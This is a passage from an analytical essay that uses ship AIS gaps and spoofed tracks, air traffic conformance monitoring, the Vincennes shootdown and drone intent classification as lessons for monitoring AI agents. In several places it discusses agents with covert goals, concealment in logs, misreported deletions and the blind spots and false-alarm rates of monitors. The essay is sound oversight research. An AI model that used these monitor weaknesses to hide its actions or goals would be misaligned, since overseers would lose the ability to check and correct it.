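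Crews can have a lawful purpose even when they switch off their transponders deliberately. Many of the suspicious gaps involved vessels in their own country's waters, notably those of China and Italy. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that these crews were hiding good fishing spots from competitors, who can also read AIS. An alarm that treated such a gap as a sign of crime would be wrong, even though the crew had switched off the transponder on purpose. An overseer who finds gaps in an agent's logs has the same difficulty telling concealment from faults and ordinary privacy.

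There are too many gaps to investigate each one. Bavikadi and colleagues cite a count of about 800,000 "dark activity" events a month between 2020 and 2022, made by Windward, a maritime intelligence company. Windward sells tools for finding such activity, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a tenth as many would overwhelm any coastguard.

### False tracks that look normal

A ship's AIS track can also be complete and plausible but false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes an investigation that began with nine Swedish naval vessels whose tracks showed them on manoeuvres in February 2021. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Whoever made such tracks carefully placed most of them near ports and in busy waters, where warships normally broadcast AIS. A detector that looks for unusual routes would have been unlikely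 to flag them.

AIS messages carry technical data beyond position, course and speed, and the analysts found that the false Swedish messages shared a distinctive pattern in those data. A search for the same pattern found suspect tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

The analysts checked the suspect tracks against satellite images taken when the ships were supposedly in view. The European radar satellite Sentinel-1 captures images of most places in Europe about every other day, works through cloud and reliably detects ships longer than 50 metres. Optical images from Sentinel-2 show more detail, but clouds can block them. The analysts matched images to the tracks of 15 vessels from seven countries. The images showed no ship at the reported position whenever a track had the suspect pattern, but always showed one when the same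 vessels' messages looked normal.

One false track placed the British aircraft carrier *HMS Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships off the coast of Ireland. The satellite image shows none of them, and photographs and news reports put them in port elsewhere. Another track showed an American survey ship, the *Bruce C. Heezen*, entering the Baltic four days before it appeared off Virginia, too soon for any ship to have made the crossing. In June 2021, AIS showed *HMS Defender* sailing from Odessa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea while a live webcam showed it at the dock in Odessa.

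This is much better evidence than a score on artificial anomalies, because the images are independent of AIS and the analysts also checked tracks they believed to be genuine. But it covers only 15 of the nearly 100 suspect vessels, because many of the other tracks didn't coincide with an image. It also doesn't give a detection rate for forgeries in general, because the search would have missed a forger who got the technical data right.

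The images also don't show who made the tracks or why. Global Fishing Watch suggests that someone may have been testing a technique or trying to spread distrust. The analysts had earlier traced another set of false tracks, of sailing boats in the mid-Atlantic, to a website that ran simulated races. Its made-up positions had ended up in a public AIS feed, apparently without anyone meaning to deceive a coastguard.

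For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a satellite image is the log kept by the service that receives its requests, such as Amazon's in the Terraform example. If the agent reports that it deleted only temporary files, an auditor can check this against the storage provider's record without having to infer the agent's goals.

### Searching for dark vessels

A satellite can photograph a ship that has switched off AIS, but only if someone knows roughly where to look. Bavikadi and colleagues treat this as a problem of abduction, or reasoning towards the best explanation. Their program divides the sea into cells of about 5.5 square kilometres and labels those near ports, those where ships often anchor, and those where ships tend to slow down or turn sharply. From past tracks, it learns how often one kind of cell follows another:

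confidence = (times B followed A) / (times A occurred)

One rule the program learned, with a confidence of at least 0.9, is that a ship that slows down and then changes course sharply is behaving normally. When a ship stops transmitting its position, the program ranks the cells it could have moved to by how normal the move would be, and returns the top few as places to search.

The researchers took the tracks of 614 vessels in the Black Sea, hid the second half of each test track, and used an abductive program to search for it. With a search area of 30 square kilometres, the program's detection rate, the share of cells on the hidden route that it found, was 0.99. The deep-learning method they compared it with peaked at 0.57, with a search area of about 82 square kilometres. The abductive program also worked with very little training data, and an analyst can trace each of its suggestions back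 to the rules behind it.

Nearly all of these test ships were behaving normally, and the researchers had hidden part of their tracks. The program searches where a normal ship would go next, so it may do worse with a crew that stopped transmitting to go somewhere abnormal. When the researchers started the hidden section at points where the AIS signal had dropped out or the ship had stayed put unusually long, accuracy fell only slightly. They leave for future work the case of crews who actively try to defeat the program.

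An industry partner had also confirmed AIS tampering on four tracks, using outside evidence. To cover the confirmed activity, the program had to search between 13 and 54 square kilometres, or 4% to 17% of the possible area. This is a useful reduction, but judging from these figures, each possible area was only about 300 square kilometres, roughly a square 17 km on a side. Four cases are also too few to estimate how often the program would fail. When the program finds a ship, someone still has to work out what the ship was doing there.

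### What the track of the Eagle S left open

On 25 December 2024, the *Eagle S*, an oil tanker linked to Russia, dragged its anchor for about 90 km along the Baltic seabed and damaged five undersea cables. The ship's movements and the damage are well documented, but the track would look the same whether the crew dropped the anchor on purpose, failed to notice that it had dropped by accident, or noticed and carried on.

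The most telling evidence about the crew came from their conversation with Finnish authorities. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the authorities contacted the ship after the first cable broke, and the crew falsely replied that both anchors were up and secured. The ship then sailed on for more than three hours and cut four more cables. This counts heavily against an innocent accident, though a crew that hadn't checked the anchors might have given the same answer. An overseer who had only the ship's track would not have known what the crew said.

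The Finnish courts have so far ruled mainly on whether they may try the case. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case in October 2025. The court considered the damage an "incident of navigation", which only the ship's flag state or the crew's home countries may prosecute under the law of the sea. The Helsinki Court of Appeal disagreed on 27 August 2026. It accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident, but held that the crew's conduct after the authorities made contact took the case outside that rule. It sent the case back to the District Court for a trial on the merits, and gave the parties until 26 October to seek leave to appeal to the Supreme Court. The three accused officers have left Finland.

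The track is even less useful for determining whether the crew acted on anyone's orders. Martin reports that officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas described growing confidence within their governments that a series of similar cable breaks were accidents, not directed by the Kremlin, though many people had suspected a Russian sabotage campaign.

A later case shows what kind of evidence can persuade a court. On 31 December 2025, the cargo ship *Fitburg* dragged its anchor gear for about 130 km across the Gulf of Finland and damaged two telecommunications cables. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg the day before. These findings made an equipment failure much less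 likely. On 5 November 2026, the court convicted the captain and the boatswain of aggravated sabotage after concluding that both knew the ship was dragging its anchor. The Insider's *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables* (2026) reports sentences of three and a half years for the captain and two years and ten months for the boatswain.

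## Comparing actions with a declared plan in air traffic control

An air traffic controller usually knows where an aircraft should go, unlike a coastguard, who often has to guess a ship's destination. The controller has the flight plan filed by the airline and amends it by radio with instructions and permissions, called clearances. Conformance monitoring means checking that the aircraft follows its plan and clearances.

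The plan and clearances give an expected state, such as a position and a direction of travel. Radar, or the aircraft's own broadcasts, give the observed state. Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, combine the differences into one number, the residual:

residual = average of |observed − expected| / limit

Each limit is set so that a conforming aircraft should stay within it 95% of the time, and a residual above 1 raises an alert. With limits of 0.5 nautical miles for sideways position and 5 degrees for direction, an aircraft 0.3 nautical miles off its route and 8 degrees off its direction scores 0.6 and 1.6. The residual is the average of the two, 1.1, which raises an alert that position alone would not have raised.

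In the simulation, an aircraft flew straight when it should have turned. A monitor that used only position detected this after 23 seconds. Adding direction cut the time to 8 seconds, and adding roll angle cut it to 4, though with more noise. A monitor that used position and the autopilot's target direction took 1 second. The target is a setting inside the aircraft that shows where it is about to go, so it is closer to an agent's chain of thought than to its actions.

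Reynolds and Hansman also tried to infer what a deviating aircraft was doing by computing a residual for each of several possible routes, much like scoring candidate goals for an AI agent. They tested this on an aircraft that turned a minute late. "Flying straight on" fitted best while the turn was overdue, and the assigned route fitted best again once the aircraft turned. An alert during that minute would have been correct about the deviation, even though the pilot was only turning late.

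### Tolerance and delay

A wider tolerance produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real departure. Suppose an aircraft flying at 425 knots turns 10 degrees off its route. It drifts sideways at 425 × sin 10°, or about 74 knots, which is 1.2 nautical miles a minute. Reynolds and Hansman (2003), in *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches*, analysed test flights by a Boeing 737. During normal straight flight, its radar positions had a standard deviation of about 0.375 miles around the route. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, and the radar reports every 12 seconds, the trade looks like this:

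| Tolerance (nautical miles) | Average time between false alarms for one aircraft | Delay in detecting the 10-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 1 | 26 minutes | 49 seconds |
| 1.5 | 53 hours | 73 seconds |
| 8 | Practically never | 390 seconds |

By this reasoning, 1.5 miles would be a sensible choice for a single aircraft, though real errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. But the main American system of the time used 8 miles at common cruising altitudes, twice the width of a typical airway.

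Reynolds and Hansman found a published analysis behind the thresholds of only one system, which monitors aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. Its designers recorded more than 4,000 approaches at Memphis to see how far pilots normally stray, and measured how quickly controllers and pilots react. They then simulated many dangerous turns to find a boundary that would keep the collision risk below 4 in 100 million for each pair of approaches. An aircraft can stray only about 700 feet before it crosses that boundary. Designers of agent monitors could copy this method by first working out how long a reviewer takes to stop an agent and how much harm the agent could do in the meantime.

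### When the plan on file is out of date

The 8-mile tolerance makes more sense because the computer often has the wrong plan. Controllers change routes by voice and don't always type in the change. Reynolds and Hansman cite observations at several American control centres in 1997 and 1999, in which as many as 70% to 80% of spoken route clearances had no matching entry in the computer. Aircraft often appeared more than 4 miles off course while following the controller's instructions exactly. On one of the test flights, the aircraft strayed up to 40 miles from the route on file, apparently because a controller had sent it straight to a later waypoint. More accurate radar would not have helped, because the error was in the route on file.

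The problem is worst near airports. Controllers there line up arriving aircraft by giving each pilot a series of headings, which they choose as traffic develops and don't enter into the computer. Departures work similarly, and one test flight was up to 12 miles from its filed route soon after take-off. During a descent from cruising altitude, the assigned altitude in the computer was 11,000 feet below the aircraft for about five minutes, probably because the pilot was free to choose when to start descending. The plan becomes reliable again on final approach, where radio beams mark out a single path to the runway, which is why the parallel-runway system can use such a tight limit.

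In *Trajectory Clustering and an Application to Airspace Monitoring* (2010), Gariel, Srivastava and Feron therefore replaced the plan with learned traffic patterns. They took about 30,000 tracks of aircraft landing at San Francisco and described each by 50 points, including position, heading and distance from the centre of the area. They compressed each description to five numbers, then grouped tracks that lay close together. The groups serve as the normal arrival routes. A live tool compares the last 80 seconds of each flight with pieces of these routes and flags the flight if no piece is close enough.

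The clustering left 19.5% of tracks outside every group. Most of these were aircraft circling in holding patterns, taking large detours on a controller's instructions or flying shortcuts. Outliers were more common at night, mostly because light traffic lets controllers approve direct routes. Since these aircraft were doing what controllers told them, Gariel and colleagues are sensible to treat a rise in outliers as a sign that controllers are busy and may need fewer arrivals, not as evidence about pilots. Their tool would also miss some deviations that a plan-based monitor would catch. The only part of the plan it has is the destination airport, so a pilot who ignored an instruction and flew a different common route would look normal.

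### Conflict alerts and how controllers respond

Short-term conflict alert works without a plan. It projects each aircraft's track forward by a minute or two and warns the controller if two aircraft will come too close. In a basic version, r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity. If neither changes course, they are closest after

t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

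Two airliners are flying at the same height, both at 480 knots. One is 16 miles west of the point where their paths cross, heading east, and the other is 19 miles south of it, heading north. They will be closest in about 2.2 minutes, when they will be 2.1 miles apart. The usual minimum separation is 3 or 5 miles, so the controller gets an alert.

A straight-line projection doesn't account for what the pilots are about to do. If an aircraft is climbing fast towards another but has clearance to level off 1,000 feet below it, the projection shows it passing through the other's altitude and triggers a nuisance alert.

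False and nuisance alerts are common. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts and judged 47% of the alerts false. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), reports 45% of 495 alerts, with a range of 28% to 58% across centres. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts en route between airports and 44% of those near airports were nuisances, as were 91% of en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded, while Wickens and colleagues judged the radar tracks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

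*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers at American facilities did not respond to most alerts. Many of the alerts were very brief, and controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues found no "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm they distrust because it is usually wrong. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, nor more cases of aircraft getting too close.

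This is encouraging, but I would be careful about applying it to people who review alarms about AI agents. Controllers watch the same aircraft continuously, know what they told each pilot and can usually see a conflict developing without help. A reviewer who opens an agent's log because of an alarm has none of this context and depends far more on the alarm being right. Conditions also vary within aviation. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) counted 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, about one a day, and warns that controllers may ignore alerts if frequent false ones sound the same as other alarms.

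### How many airspace violations were hostile

When a pilot flies into restricted airspace, it is usually clear that the flight broke a rule but harder to tell why. In *Homeland Security*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, D'Agostino (2005) reports about 3,400 airspace violations between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2004. About 88% involved general aviation, which covers private and business flying but not airlines. Some pilots were avoiding bad weather or had made navigation errors. Others had not checked for new restrictions, or were already in the air when one took effect. Short notice probably explains only a minority of cases, since *Violations of Temporary Flight Restrictions and Air Defense Identification Zones*, a study in NASA's archive, suggests that most violations occurred where the restriction had been in place for some time.

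Violations were most concentrated around Washington. AVweb's *…While Pilots Continue To Violate TFRs* reports that the GAO found pilots had violated the capital's air defence zone more than 1,000 times, over 40% of the national total, and that no violation had been shown to be related to terrorism. These figures imply roughly 2,500 violations nationally. If one in 800 had been a terrorist flight, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding none among 2,500, so the true share was probably lower. AVweb's *Stunning Number Of TFR Violations Since 9/11* reports a later count, from government data, of 6,658 violations, 3,254 of them linked to Washington's security.

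However, a terrorist who wanted to test the defences would try to look like a lost pilot, a possibility D'Agostino raises. The records would probably list a successful test as a navigation error. She also found that the agencies had no common definition of a violation, which makes any count approximate. The period she covers starts the day after hijackers used four airliners as weapons, so a low share of hostile flights doesn't mean the government could safely ignore violations.

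Officials deal with this by gathering more evidence as the danger grows. If an aircraft strays but isn't heading for a protected site, controllers watch it and try to reach the pilot by radio. If its speed or direction looks threatening, fighters can intercept it. Fox News reported that jets had taken off on such missions more than 2,000 times since the September 2001 attacks. Officers may also question the pilot after the aircraft lands. The pilot's response to a radio call or an intercepting fighter gives officials evidence they couldn't get from the original track. A platform could similarly hold an agent's suspicious request and ask the operator to explain it.

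### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's crew misread its track as that of an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The ship's recordings, which US Navy investigators later studied, contradicted the crew on the most important points. The airliner was climbing steadily along an established air route, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. A crew member reported a military code, which the investigators thought had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Some later analysts trace the reported descent to a change in the airliner's track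 number, after which its old number belonged to a distant American aircraft that was descending.

The ship carried a list of scheduled flights, so the crew could compare the track with a declared plan. A sailor checked the list but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The timetable and the ship's clocks were also in different time zones. The crew sent radio warnings, but many went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The warnings on the civilian distress frequency didn't identify the flight by name, so its pilots may not have realised the warnings were meant for them.

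The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had heard warnings about F-14s at Bandar Abbas. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack led crew members to distort the data without realising it. A better sensor would have helped little, since the ship already had the correct altitude reading. An overseer who has just read about a rogue agent could misread a log in the same way, particularly if records from two agents are mixed up. One precaution is to have somebody who doesn't know about the suspicion check the basic facts first.

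### Checking spoken clearances by program

Software that understood radio calls could fill in the clearances that controllers don't type. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational*, built such a system. It transcribes each call, and a language model turns the text into a structured event, such as "controller tells flight AZA545 to descend to level 120". The system merges these events with surveillance data into one timed record, then checks the record against rules taken largely from international procedures. One rule requires pilots to repeat an instruction back:

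G(instruction → F≤30 readback)

G means "at every point in the record" and F≤30 means "within 30 seconds". Until the 30 seconds are up, the result is inconclusive. Another type of rule forbids an action, such as landing, until somebody authorises it. Each alert lists the broken rule and the events that broke it.

To test the system on real traffic, the researchers had people review three busy hours of recordings from an airport near Pittsburgh. The reviewers found 12 violations, mostly involving readbacks. The best version of the system had a detection rate of 0.92 and a precision of 0.79, which works out to 11 of the 12 caught with 3 false alarms. With a different language model and the same rules, the detection rate fell to 0.33, so the hard part is turning speech into events. The system also gave the right answer in all 1,495 artificial situations, which the researchers made by altering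 real events to satisfy or break the rules. This result shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't show whether the rules are the right ones.

Luvini and colleagues also replayed two accidents from the official reports. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, an airliner's collision-avoidance system told the crew to climb while they were descending on a controller's instruction. The automatic advice takes priority, and the program flagged the violation 31 seconds before the collision. At Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, the crew of Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The program flagged this 19 seconds before impact. The replays used reconstructed data, and the researchers knew what had gone wrong, so live performance could well be worse. Both crews broke procedures without meaning any harm, and the program checks only whether procedures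 were followed.

### Why an agent's task is a looser baseline

Rules like these would carry over to AI agents fairly easily. "Don't apply a permission change until a person approves it" has the same form as the landing rule, and a program could check it against a log that records approvals. If approvals are stored elsewhere, the program will report violations that never happened. Luvini and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with clearances that a controller gave before the recording began.

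An overseer can also compare an agent's actions with its assigned task, but the task is much vaguer than a flight plan. A flight plan implies a position for every minute of the flight, so a monitor can measure a deviation in miles. In the Terraform example, reading the payroll would clearly be outside the task. But the request doesn't specify which configuration files to read, what order to work in or how narrow the new permissions should be, and there is no agreed unit for how far an action deviates from the task.

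A deployer could tighten the baseline by having the agent submit a plan before it starts, listing the files it will change and the permissions it needs. Somebody other than the agent would have to approve the plan, because an agent with a covert goal could ask for broad permissions in advance. Honest agents would also depart from their plans, for instance when a test fails and the fix is in another file. Users change their minds during a job too, and an overseer who doesn't receive their messages is like the air traffic computer that didn't receive the new clearance. Tight limits therefore make sense only for steps that an agent can specify exactly in advance and that could do serious harm, such as payments, deletions and permission changes. Controllers similarly set tight limits for the final approach to a runway.

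## Judging the intent of an unidentified drone

The crew guarding an airport against drones has no flight plan to compare a track with. Hostile drones don't broadcast their identity or destination, but many harmless ones don't either. The track is also short, because radar picks up small objects late. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) lists a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar) of about 0.01 square metres for a DJI Phantom, a common quadcopter. The echo is proportional to the cross-section and weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that can just detect a one-square-metre object at 10 km will detect the Phantom at about 3.2 km. A drone flying straight in at 20 metres per second covers that distance in under three minutes, and the crew may have only seconds if buildings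 hide it for most of the way.

### Four judgements behind one alarm

An alarm that a hostile drone is approaching combines four judgements, and the crew can get each of them wrong.

| Step | What the crew must decide | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether there is an object at all | Echoes from road traffic form a false track |
| Classification | Whether the object is a drone | A bird or a distant aircraft passes for one |
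| Destination | Where the drone is going | The drone turns away before the runway |
| Hostility | Whether whoever sent it means harm | A lost hobbyist looks like an attacker |

Suppose a crew is 99% sure that there is an object, 90% sure that the object, if real, is a drone, and 90% sure that the drone, if it is one, is heading for the runway. The chance that all three are true is about 80%. If one in 50 drones that head for the runway is hostile, the chance of an attack is only 1.6%. Better radar can make the crew more certain about the first three judgments, but it does very little to show whether the drone is hostile.

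Researchers often use "intent" for the third step. *Detection of malicious intent in non-cooperative drone surveillance*, an early paper from a group at Cambridge, is about drones that leave their permitted area or head for a prohibited one. A surveyor's drone that accidentally drifts over the boundary would also fit that description.

### Estimating the destination

Liang, Ahmad and Godsill (2023), in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition*, estimate a drone's position and its destination together. They treat the destination as an invisible leader that pulls the drone along. In one dimension, the model is

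dv = η(r − x)dt − ρv dt + σdB

Here x is the drone's position, v its velocity and r its destination. The pull η(r − x) grows with the drone's distance from its destination, ρv is drag, and σdB is random disturbance. The model resembles d'Afflisio's for ships, but it pulls the drone towards a place instead of towards a velocity.

With η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.2, for example, pull and drag balance at 10 metres per second when the drone is 1 km from its destination, and at 5 metres per second when it is 500 metres away. A drone that slows down is therefore probably nearing its destination. This assumption suits a quadcopter that will stop and hover, but a drone built to crash into its target may not slow down at all, and the model would tend to place its destination too far ahead. Liang and colleagues note this difference in arrival speed and say that the model could include the speed at the destination.

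The destination can change during the flight. In the simplest version of the model, r drifts a little all the time. In a version better suited to drones that fly between preset waypoints, r stays fixed for a while and then jumps somewhere else at a random moment. The program doesn't know when the jumps happen, so it works through many possibilities at once:

1. It invents many histories of when the destination changed. Each history is called a particle.
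2. For each particle, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking objects from noisy measurements, predicts the next radar reading.
3. When the reading arrives, the filter corrects its estimates of position, velocity and destination. Radar never measures the destination, but if the drone is further left than predicted, its destination is probably further left too.
4. The program raises the weight of particles that predicted the reading well and lowers the weight of the others. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the rest.

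Each particle ends up with a bell curve over possible destinations. The share of the curve inside a protected zone is that particle's probability for the zone, and the overall probability is the weighted average of these probabilities. For example, if three particles have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and zone probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, the overall probability is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.58.

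This is the probability that the drone's current destination is in the zone, which differs from the probability that it will enter the zone. A drone may cross a runway on its way to a park, or visit a harmless waypoint and then fly to the runway.

The crew can draw a new zone at any time without retraining anything. Another version of the model scores a list of named destinations, as in Bayesian goal recognition, and also scores the possibility that the drone is going to none of them. That possibility is much easier to score for drones than for software agents, because an unlisted destination is still a point in space, so the model can spread its probability over a map and compute how well the track fits.

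### How early the method warned

Liang and colleagues first simulated 100 drone tracks, each with three to five waypoints and radar errors of 15 metres. The version with jumps located the destinations with a typical error of 14 metres, compared with 19 metres for the drifting version. The version with a list of destinations had a typical error of 12 metres, but its list contained the true waypoints.

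They then used real data from a Thales radar designed to spot small drones at up to 7.5 km. The radar had recorded a 3.5 kg quadcopter surveying a site near the port of Antwerp, along with some unidentified aircraft, such as microlights. Modelling the destination barely improved the tracking of the quadcopter, with an average error of 12.6 metres against 13.4 for an ordinary Kalman filter. But the method predicted waypoints well before the drone reached them, and when the drone left its permitted area, the method predicted early on that it would return.

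For the threat test, the researchers drew an imaginary protected zone near the radar and followed two objects. The estimated probability that the zone was the object's destination stayed low for the one that never posed a threat. For the other, it passed 50% as much as 20 to 30 seconds before the object entered the zone. An object moving at 15 metres per second covers 300 to 450 metres in that time, which is enough time to point a camera at it but probably not to find its pilot.

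Two tracks are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The test also can't show whether the method recognises hostility, because the zone was imaginary. The second object's operator had presumably done nothing wrong, and the method would have given an attacker on the same track the same score.

### Recognising what a drone is for

In *Hybrid Deep Neural Networks for Drone High Level Intent Classification* (2023), Fraser, Perrusquía and colleagues at Cranfield University tried to recognise the purpose of a flight instead of its destination. They took position records from fewer than 400 real flights, simulated radar tracks of each flight from seven places and at two noise levels, and cut the tracks into short pieces. A neural network then sorted the pieces into four purposes: mapping an area, flying from point to point, delivering a package and flying round a perimeter.

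| Length of track seen | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 92.2% | 95.9% |
| 16 seconds | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| 32 seconds | 95.7% | 98.5% |
| 64 seconds | 96.6% | 99.0% |

These figures are impressive for only eight seconds of track. But the labels came with the data, and *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning*, a later paper from the same team (Perrusquía, Guo and colleagues, 2024), shows that the flights for each purpose came largely from a single public dataset. Most of the perimeter flights, for instance, were made by a fixed-wing aircraft, and most of the deliveries by a quadcopter, so the network may partly have learned to tell the aircraft apart. Perrusquía and colleagues also describe dividing short pieces of track, rather than whole flights, between training and testing. If pieces of the same flight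 ended up in both, the test was easier than judging a new drone would be.

None of the four purposes is hostile, and a burglar and a security guard might fly the same perimeter. The team therefore added a novelty detector, a second network that compresses each track and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar kinds of flight well and unfamiliar ones badly. Fraser and colleagues treat a large error as a sign of a possibly malicious drone, and set the threshold at

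threshold = mean training error + 3 × standard deviation

If the errors follow a bell curve, about one innocent piece of track in 740 will exceed this threshold. A ten-minute flight contains 75 eight-second pieces, so if their errors are independent, roughly one innocent flight in ten would raise an alarm. The true rate could well be higher, because the average error on eight-second pieces was 0.18 for the training data but 0.43 for the test data and 1.02 for the validation data. The average error on the unfamiliar flights was more than 4.7 million. Such a large gap suggests that these flights differed grossly from the training flights, perhaps in scale, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a hostile drone that flies almost normally.

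Perrusquía and colleagues went further and tried to recover a drone's reward function, although they acknowledge that several could produce the same behaviour. Their algorithm got close to the true reward function in simulation because they also gave it the drone's control signals, its intended path and the values of the reward itself, none of which a radar crew has. The study's anomalous flights were mostly ordinary circles and spirals flown fast, on which the drone strayed from its intended path. Perrusquía and Guo's earlier paper, *Drone's Objective Inference using Policy Error Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also relied on sensors that send their data to the observer.

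### Simulated attacks

Other researchers include attacks among their categories, but they simulate the flights. Kaza, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *An Intent Modeling and Inference Framework*, define each intent as a sequence of regions a drone is likely to pass through. They simulated more than 2,000 direct-attack, surveillance and harmless flights and trained a network on simulated radar tracks of them. In three dimensions, the network was right 78% of the time after 5 seconds of tracking and 91% after 15 seconds. In two dimensions, the figures were 83% and 94%.

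In one example, the network that used 5-second windows misclassified an attack as surveillance with increasing confidence, while the network that used 15-second windows classified the same flight correctly. Some confusion is inevitable because, under Kaza and colleagues' definitions, an attacker may pass through the same three regions as a surveillance drone before turning in. Until that turn, the two can be told apart only by how they fly.

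In the simulation, attacking drones flew at 15 to 25 metres per second, surveillance drones at 5 to 15 and harmless drones at 5 to 12. Only attackers flew faster than 15, so a network could have scored well just by learning a speed threshold. Such a network would also label a fast delivery drone an attacker.

Waiting for a longer track costs time that the crew may need. Kaza and colleagues suggest training a network to balance the two by minimising

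α × (classification error) + (1 − α) × τ/T

where τ is the time of the decision and T is the time at which the drone would enter the zone. A high α favours accuracy and a low one favours speed. They did not test this rule. At 25 metres per second, the ten extra seconds that raised accuracy from 78% to 91% would bring an attacker 250 metres closer. The crew can't put a drone on hold, as a platform can with an agent's request.

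*Estimation of drone intention using trajectory frequency* (Yun, Anderson and Fioranelli, 2023) distinguished filming, smuggling and suicide attacks, again only in simulation. None of these studies tested its method on a flight known to be hostile. The UAV Attack Dataset, one of those used at Cranfield, contains attempts to feed false signals to drones, not attacks by drones. Armed forces that face attack drones presumably have tracks of hostile flights but little reason to publish them. In *A Deep Mixture of Experts Network for Drone Trajectory Intent Classification*, Fraser and colleagues say that even ordinary radar data are rarely public, for commercial and security reasons. They also warn that methods based only on destination could raise many false alarms over normal flights near a protected site. That seems likely, but none of these studies measured how many.

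### False sightings and false suspicions

Outside the laboratory, people who report drones sometimes mistake other objects for drones and sometimes wrongly judge real drones to be sinister. In late 2024, people in and around New Jersey reported mysterious drones night after night, and the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 produced leads. Four federal agencies, including the FBI, concluded in a joint statement that the sightings were a mixture of aircraft, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones, and real drones that companies, hobbyists and police were flying lawfully. Better cameras would have prevented the first kind of error but might not have prevented the second, because those witnesses had already identified the drones correctly.

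Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of error occurred, or whether one occurred at all. Reports of a drone closed London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018. Sussex Police counted 129 sightings, 109 of them by witnesses it considered credible, but never identified an operator. *Machine Learning Algorithm Offers Real-Time Warnings of a Drone's Malicious Intent*, an article on the technology site Hackster, says the reports are still unsubstantiated. The number of witnesses is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who have heard about a drone start looking for one. Police also flew their own drones to search, and the chief constable accepted that these might have caused some confusion.

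Drone sightings in the autumn of 2025 led airports including Copenhagen, Oslo, Munich and Brussels to halt flights. After Copenhagen closed for about four hours on 22 September, Danish police said that a capable operator seemed to be responsible. They had not recovered a drone and were judging from how the drones had behaved. Even if they were right about the operator's skill, that doesn't establish their purpose, since a spy, a saboteur and a show-off could all fly well. Closures are also a poor measure of how many drones there were, because an airport has to act on a plausible report at once and usually cannot check it afterwards.

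The response to drones on the US border with Mexico has itself disrupted air traffic. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reports that the use of anti-drone lasers led the Federal Aviation Administration to close airspace in Texas suddenly twice within a month. El Paso's airport closed in February. In June, a congressman was still asking for an official explanation, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure* (Lopez, 2026). The El Paso closure therefore can't count as evidence of a hostile drone or as a confirmed false alarm.

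The military has since used lasers there more often. Lopez's *US military downs 3 suspected cartel drones with laser* reports that in August it stopped three drones that the Department of War described only as suspected of links to drug cartels. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* reports that by early September, officials were claiming 11 drones shot down in less than two weeks and a 75% fall in drones "probing the border". The fall suggests that the laser deters people, but the laser would deter hobbyists as well as smugglers. To learn how often the suspicion was right, investigators would have to recover the wreckage, identify the owners and find out what the drones had been doing.

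### Autonomous flight, decoys and groups

Crews often rely on evidence other than the track, and some of it disappears when a drone flies itself. Khawaja and colleagues explain that a drone on a preset route needs no radio link to a pilot, so sensors that detect such links can't pick it up. The crew then loses its best chance of locating the operator, who could say what the flight was for. When a light aircraft strays towards Washington, officials can also learn from how the pilot responds to a warning, but the crew can't do this with a drone that flies itself.

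A decoy exploits the fact that a destination estimate doesn't measure hostility. If the decoy flies towards the protected zone like an armed drone, the estimate will correctly give it a high score, because it is heading there. Only evidence about what it carries can show that it is harmless, and while the crew looks for that evidence, they have less attention for everything else.

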